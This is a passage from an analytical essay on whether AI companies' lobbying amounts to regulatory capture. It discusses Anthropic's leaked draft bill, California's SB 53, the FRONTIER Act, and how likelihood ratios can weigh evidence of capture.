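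That motive is selfish, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the public interest. Officials can abuse a power to block models, for example by punishing a company that criticises the president, and a court is a sensible protection against this. It would protect Anthropic's competitors too. Amodei's critics needed to show that the draft went further than such protection required, and they did so on two points. Preventing political abuse doesn't require self-certification by evaluators or a ban on state courts hearing cases about catastrophic risk.

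### Anthropic's three explanations

The company changed its account of the draft over the following weeks. At first, a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

The criticism continued through the weekend, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as a company on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-promoting lab. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then gave a fuller defence. He wrote that lawmakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill and that the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices. The text left out some things Anthropic wanted, he said, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing down were too new to put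 into legal language. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that nobody expects a draft to contain everything its sponsor wants. But lawmakers also learn from a draft what its sponsor would settle for. If the company known for caring most about safety offers a weak bill, a senator has little reason to hold out for a strong one. This seems right, and it applies even if Anthropic would gladly have accepted something stricter.

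Amodei gave the third explanation in December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said he had not read the document. He said his staff had gone beyond their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete text, and that the language on preemption was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

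This may well be true, since the chief executive of a large company can't read everything. But it weakens the best defence of Anthropic's motives. The evidence that Amodei sincerely fears AI goes back to 2013, but it has little bearing on a bill he didn't read. The people who write a company's legislative proposals may care more about its legal risks than its founder does, and legislators see only the proposals.

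The leak also did some good. By late November, Amodei was publicly asking for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which is much more than the draft would have provided. A fair test of the promise to revise is whether the company includes those requests in its next private draft.

### Which kind of capture each request would be

None of these requests is proof of capture, but each would fit one form of it better than the other.

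| Request | Form it would fit, if it were capture |
|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | Entry barrier |
| Lighter duties under the EU's AI Act | Corrosive |
| OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 | Corrosive |
| Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 | Corrosive |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Entry barrier, but a low one |
| OpenAI's request for relief from state laws | Corrosive |
| Leading the Future's election spending | Corrosive |
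| Anthropic's donation to Public First Action | Entry barrier |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Corrosive |

The strictest request in the table, Altman's proposed licence, never became law, and OpenAI later opposed a milder bill. Most of the requests that succeeded made rules lighter. Anthropic appears under both headings, so its record partly supports both claims that it wants regulation and claims that it wants to avoid it.

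The companies disagreed most about whether to have strict rules. Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on SB 1047 and the ten-year freeze, and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing political groups. The companies came closest to agreeing on preemption, which OpenAI requested in 2025 and Anthropic included in its 2026 draft, though Anthropic wanted a federal safety law in exchange. This pattern fits Carpenter and Moss's expectation that firms unite more easily behind lighter regulation than behind entry barriers.

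## Which evidence can tell the two cases apart

A request can fit a form of capture without being capture. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that several generations of researchers often ignored this difference and treated a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes as capture. The two can also match because politicians are representing their voters, because the agency has good reasons to treat some firms differently, or because the same rule happens to suit both the industry and the public.

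### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter would require anyone alleging capture to establish each part of its definition. The accuser would have to state a benchmark for the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry made enough deliberate effort to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Carpenter and Moss call this the "gold standard" for a diagnosis. They concede that it may miss some real capture but think false diagnoses are far more common.

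With AI, even the benchmark is hard to state, because people disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose a test costs $10 million and a disaster would cost $100 billion. Someone who thinks the test lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000 values it at $100 million, while someone who thinks it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000 values it at $1 million. They will disagree about whether requiring the test serves the public, even if they agree about everything the companies did.

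An accuser can still meet this part of the standard by committing to a number. In the example, the test's benefits equal its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000, so a critic who calls it excessive is claiming that the true reduction is smaller, and others can dispute that claim. Engstrom makes a similar demand in *Corralling Capture*, pointing out that any charge of capture depends on a guess about what the rule would have been without it, and that people can present almost any policy as serving the public.

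In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests that one possible benchmark is what Congress wrote into the law. An agency that keeps departing from its statute to please an industry would look captured. This is a sensible test for agencies, but most accusations about AI concern how the laws themselves are written, and nobody can check whether a statute is captured by comparing it with itself. Lodge (2014) notes in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* that Carpenter uses separate indicators for agencies and statutes.

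It is also hard to show that AI policy has shifted, because most of it is too new to have an earlier policy to compare it with. Earlier drafts can sometimes be used instead. The maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act fell by 90 percent after pressure from the industry, which is clearly a change in the industry's favor. But the original draft only showed what the bill's sponsors wanted. If those penalties were too high, the amendment brought the law closer to the public interest.

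It is hard to prove that an industry helped cause a rule, even when it is easy to assume. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which spared existing stations some competition. Scholars later treated this as a classic case of capture. According to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose more spectrum to commercial stations. The broadcasters were split, and some gave the strongest support for expansion. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter call the evidence of capture in this case "essentially zero".

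AI safety bills also have many supporters besides companies, so anyone who alleges capture has to ask whether a bill would have passed without the companies' help. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 although Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, so a strict safety bill can reach a governor's desk without the leading companies' support.

### How much a piece of evidence should change the odds

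Few accusations will meet Carpenter's full standard soon, but evidence that falls short of proof can still make capture more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rule is captured, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rule is honest:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that small firms lose market share with probability 0.9 under a captured rule and 0.8 under an honest one. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so someone who began with a 50 percent estimate of capture should raise it to 53 percent after seeing small firms lose share. Other evidence might have probability 0.5 under a captured rule and 0.1 under an honest one. It turns up less often, but its ratio is 5, so it would raise the same 50 percent estimate to 83 percent.

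It would take 14 independent pieces of the weaker evidence to match one piece of the stronger. "Small firms lost customers", "large firms gained customers" and "the market became more concentrated" are mostly the same finding, and a critic who counts them as three independent pieces will be far too confident.

With the same invented numbers, we would learn more if small firms did *not* lose market share under a costly rule. That outcome has probability 0.1 under capture and 0.2 under an honest rule, so the ratio is 0.5 and a 50 percent probability of capture would fall to 33 percent. Critics and defenders both tend to argue about the losses instead.

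The starting estimate also matters, so two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions. After seeing evidence with a ratio of 5, someone who first put the chance of capture at 10 percent would raise it to 36 percent, while someone who began at 50 percent would raise it to 83 percent.

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence for entry-barrier capture from weakest to strongest. Its probabilities are invented, and the ranking is easier to defend than any of them.

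| Evidence | Probability if captured | Probability if honest | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms lose market share | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Leading companies support the rule | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Independent experts oppose it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| A leading company drafted the clause | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Officials let large firms break the rule | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |
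| Officials review the rule and disregard evidence that the risk has fallen | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| An exemption unrelated to risk spares the rule's sponsor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| The sponsor rejects an equally safe, less restrictive alternative | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

### Market effects, company support and expert opinion

Market effects are the least useful evidence because honest rules produce them too. Carpenter calls the usual evidence for capture "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other theories of regulation, meaning that the theories predict the same observations. For example, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* argues that the first drugs for a disease could owe their advantage either to capture or to the regulator's wish to win over patients.

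Market effects are also easy to misread. A small AI company might lose customers in the month a law takes effect because a leading lab released a better model that month. And a critic can overstate a law's harm by choosing which period to measure, for example the first weeks of the European privacy law, before much of the damage to small vendors had faded.

Company support is slightly better evidence, since a company that wants a barrier will usually ask for it. But companies also support sound rules and rules they expect to get anyway, so the details of the rule are stronger evidence than the endorsement. OpenAI, for example, backed the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that only a developer with more than $5 billion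 in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside body to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan.

OpenAI supported a bill that would put heavier duties on leading companies than on their challengers, which is a poor way to keep challengers out. But the bill would also override state safety laws, so OpenAI may still want lighter regulation overall.

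A company can fake support for a bill by praising it when it has no chance of passing, or by praising it while letting a trade association oppose it. It could also oppose a weak bill in public to make the bill look tough. Support deserves more weight when the company has something to lose by giving it, and lobbying records deserve more weight than press releases.

An independent expert's opinion is useful evidence only if it depends on what the rule says. Praise from an expert who would praise any safety bill has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether the rule is honest or protects industry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more useful because his opinions evidently depend on each bill's content. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes him as calling an early House draft "net-negative as written" and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, "by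 far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock later criticised Anthropic's draft.

Industry money can compromise this evidence. Ten of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* named academic capture as a way companies influence policy, and Carpenter warns in his ProMarket essay that universities increasingly rely on corporations and governments for support. A more common mistake is to treat agreement about a danger as agreement about a specific rule to address it. A biologist may be right that AI could help someone make a weapon but know nothing about licensing auditors.

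### Drafting and enforcement

If a company wrote a clause, that is direct evidence that the company acted, which Carpenter's standard requires. But legislators often ask for such help, developers know things about their models that legislative staff don't, and the clause may be a good one. For a stronger case, an accuser should also show that the company's wording reached the final law and served the company better than the obvious alternatives.

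Shared wording can mislead readers about who wrote a rule. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophe by nearly the same casualty and damage figures, but the figures in both could have come from California's SB 53, so the match doesn't show that Anthropic supplied them to Congress. Readers can also miss a company's influence, because the company can pass its text to a friendly think tank or a trade association and leave no trace of its own authorship.

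Enforcement deserves more attention than it gets. Engstrom thinks capture is more likely when agencies decide individual cases than when they write general rules, because American agencies must usually publish their planned rules and take comments. Decisions not to enforce a rule are especially hard to see, and courts generally don't review them. Engstrom studied how the Justice Department decides which whistleblowers' fraud suits to join. Until he built the first large dataset, even the members of Congress who oversaw the programme had no overall view of what the department was doing.

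If officials repeatedly excuse violations by leading AI companies and punish similar ones by challengers, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. Few fines would not be strong evidence, since the companies might be obeying the law or the agency might have too few inspectors. Politics can also explain leniency. In the book edited by Carpenter and Moss, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied mine safety and found that enforcement changed with the political leadership and after highly publicised accidents. Wallach explains that officials who are not under the industry's control may still be lenient because voters elected a government that favours business.

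A regulator could fake toughness by giving a leading company a small, well-publicised fine. To check for this, a researcher would need to know which violations officials did not punish. California's penalties under SB 53 apply only to large developers, so for that law the useful comparison is between leading companies. If officials fined only the companies that had criticised the governor, for instance, that would suggest political abuse, which is a different problem from capture.

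### Reviews, exemptions and rejected alternatives

A safety rule should change when the evidence about risk changes. If testers find for several years that a feared ability does little harm, an honest regulator should relax the tests for it, while an incumbent that wanted a barrier to competitors would want to keep them. Keeping the tests is strong evidence of capture only if officials reviewed the rule, because legislatures leave many outdated laws in place through inertia. This evidence usually becomes available only years after the vote.

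Companies can distort a review by paying for the studies behind it. A requirement to renew the rule every few years can help companies that want no rule, because they need only block the renewal. A fair review must be able to either tighten or loosen the rule. The FRONTIER Act as introduced fails this test in one respect, because it would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. King objects that the computing threshold might need to fall as training methods improve. A threshold that can only rise would be an odd entry barrier, since each increase would exempt more companies, but it could slowly weaken the law.

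An exemption unrelated to risk is suspicious when it helps the people who asked for the rule. For example, a law might require new frontier models to pass a test but permanently exempt all models already on the market. If the old models were just as dangerous, the exemption would protect only their makers. But honest legislators sometimes accept exemptions like this to get a bill passed, and a short one may just give companies time to prepare. A sponsor could also disguise such an exemption as a measure of risk, for example by exempting any model with two years of safe use, which no new model could have.

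The most useful evidence comes from choices between rules that protect safety about equally well, as in Yandle's model case of coal-plant scrubbers. A company that wants to keep competitors out has a reason to insist on the rule that excludes more of them, while a company that cares only about safety does not.

This evidence is also easy to misuse, because opponents of a rule can nearly always name an alternative and call it equally safe. Rejecting an alternative counts against the sponsor only if the sponsor knew about it and there is good evidence that it would have worked as well. The sponsor's stated reason for rejecting it also matters. "Nobody has tried this on a model that can design a virus" is a reasonable answer the first time, but less convincing after three successful trials. A sponsor could also fake openness by offering to accept a milder alternative only once it was clear that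 the alternative would fail.

### California's revenue floor

A leading company trying to keep competitors out would probably not choose SB 53's revenue floor, because it spares well-funded challengers most of the law's duties. Suppose such a company would accept this floor with probability 0.1, while an honest legislature would choose it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so if entry-barrier capture and honest lawmaking seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of capture falls from 50 to 17 percent.

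The revenue floor is still an exemption unrelated to risk, because a model doesn't become safer when its maker earns less. But it doesn't exempt the leading companies that endorsed the law. An honest legislature could have chosen it to protect small businesses, or because revenue is easy to check. The law also provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, so California has a way to correct the floor if low-revenue companies start to build dangerous models.

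New York's floor and California's have much the same effect, but New York's is better evidence of corrosive capture because it replaced a spending test after pressure from the industry. It still isn't strong evidence, since New York may simply have wanted to match California's law.

The clause could be improved whatever the motive behind it. King points out a similar gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose top tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending. A research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid that tier because it had too little revenue. King would cover companies that meet either threshold. California could do the same, as Anthropic's own framework does. If a leading company proposed that change to SB 53, critics would presumably call it an attack on challengers, and it would in fact burden them. The change would still be justified if the challengers'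 models were as dangerous as the leaders'.

### A licence to release open weights

None of the three state laws requires a licence to publish a model's weights. If a federal bill did, we could say very little about whether it was capture without knowing the details. It would probably remove some cheap competitors from the market whether it was meant to improve safety or to protect the industry. Support from companies that sell closed models would raise suspicion slightly.

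The conditions for getting the licence would be more revealing. Suppose the sponsors insisted that developers be able to recall every copy of a model, which no open developer can do. If the sponsors knew they could instead require a safety test with the safeguards removed, and had good evidence that this was as safe, their insistence on recall would be the strongest kind of evidence in the table.

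Once the licensing office started work, its refusals would provide more evidence. Suppose it tested ten open and ten closed models, letting the testers modify each one as much as a real user could, and five of each kind failed. If it refused only the ten that failed, its decisions would match the risk. If it also refused the five open models that passed, it would have to explain why. It might reasonably require a wider margin of safety for a release that nobody can undo, but open models that passed easily should still get their licences.

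The office should also relax its restrictions when equally capable weights are already free to download. Suppose a Chinese developer published a model as good at hacking as the best American ones. Refusing a licence to a similar American model would then prevent much less harm, but it would still protect closed developers from a competitor. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk accounts for this by counting help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". A licensing law without such a provision would deserve more suspicion, as would an office that ignored the provision.

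The office might have an honest reason to keep refusing, for example if the American model was easier to use or better at biology. It should be able to show that with test results.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

The evidence is better for Anthropic's leaked draft, which combined self-certified evaluators with preemption. Anthropic admits it wrote the text, and its earlier framework shows that it knew about alternatives. The House draft of June 2026 would have had the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act had kept government licensing in July.

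Preemption of state law is weak evidence of capture on its own, since nearly every serious federal proposal includes it and legislators may simply want one national standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate plan that combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block models. Preemption is more suspicious when combined with self-certification, because it prevents states from stepping in if the evaluators prove too lenient.

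Since the draft would do little to keep out challengers, we should compare three explanations instead of two. The company may have wanted a barrier to entry (entry-barrier capture), it may have wanted weak oversight (corrosive capture), or its proposal may have been honest. We start by giving each a one-third chance. We then assume, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a company combining self-certification with preemption is 0.1 if it wanted a barrier, 0.5 if it wanted weak oversight and 0.2 if it was honest. The chance that it wanted weak oversight rises to about 63 percent, the chance that it was honest falls to 25 percent, and the chance that it wanted a barrier falls to about 13 percent.

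The honest explanation remains plausible because evaluators who certified themselves could start sooner. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a market of private evaluators will take years to set up, while the bill would override state laws immediately and with no end date. A company might also distrust a government that could withdraw an evaluator's licence for political reasons, as Anthropic had cause to in 2026.

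A company's response to a compromise would separate these motives fairly well. Evaluators could certify themselves for the first two years. After that they would need a licence, and they could appeal to a court against political interference. State laws would stay in force until enough licensed evaluators were at work. A company worried about delay and political abuse should accept these terms, because they address both. If it refused without a good reason, the honest explanation would become much less likely.

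Even strong evidence about Anthropic's motives would not yet meet Carpenter's standard, because Congress has not passed the draft and no policy has changed. For now, one could show at most an attempt at capture.

### When a rule is both sound and self-serving

The likelihood ratios compare a captured rule with an honest one, but many real rules are partly both. A company may ask for a useful safety test and also obtain a clause that lets only its favourite auditors run it. Moss and Carpenter write the value of such a rule as

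B − K − C

where B is the rule's benefit, K is its ordinary cost and C is the further loss due to capture. Suppose a testing law prevents $100 million of expected harm, costs $40 million to follow, and costs the public another $20 million because of the auditor clause. It is still worth $40 million. Repealing the law would throw that away, while deleting the clause would raise its value to $60 million. This is weak capture. If the clause cost $70 million instead, the law would do $10 million more harm than good, and the capture would be strong.

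A captured law can be compared with other feasible laws as well as with having no rule at all. If the captured law is worth $40 million and Congress could replace it with one worth $50 million, it should do so. But if deleting the clause is just as feasible, that is better than either.

The dispute about risk affects this calculation too. Someone who thinks the law prevents only $50 million of harm would value it at $10 million without the auditor clause and at minus $10 million with it. Two people could therefore agree that a company had captured a clause, and agree on its cost, but still disagree about whether to repeal the law until the clause is removed.

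A legislator can often judge a clause by its effects without settling whether capture occurred. The probability of capture matters more when deciding whom to trust with the next decision. For example, a company that has slipped one self-serving clause into a good law shouldn't choose the auditors or write the test.

Some self-serving influence is hard to remove because it comes with knowledge the government needs. Moss and Carpenter describe ways to limit it, such as hiring experts who don't depend on the industry, appointing an official devil's advocate inside the agency, and giving consumers and state officials a formal role in making rules. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could choose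 to receive the companies' safety reports and help enforce the law. But ARI points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, a serious omission if employees are often the first to know about them.

Someone also has to look for capture after a law passes. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter welcomes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's proposal to have inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within, do this, though he worries that they are too busy. He also suggests publishing a set of criteria for measuring capture. For AI, the criteria could include how often officials excuse violations by the largest developers and how often they reject models that have passed their tests. An agency would have to record these decisions from its first day, because the records would be very hard to reconstruct later.
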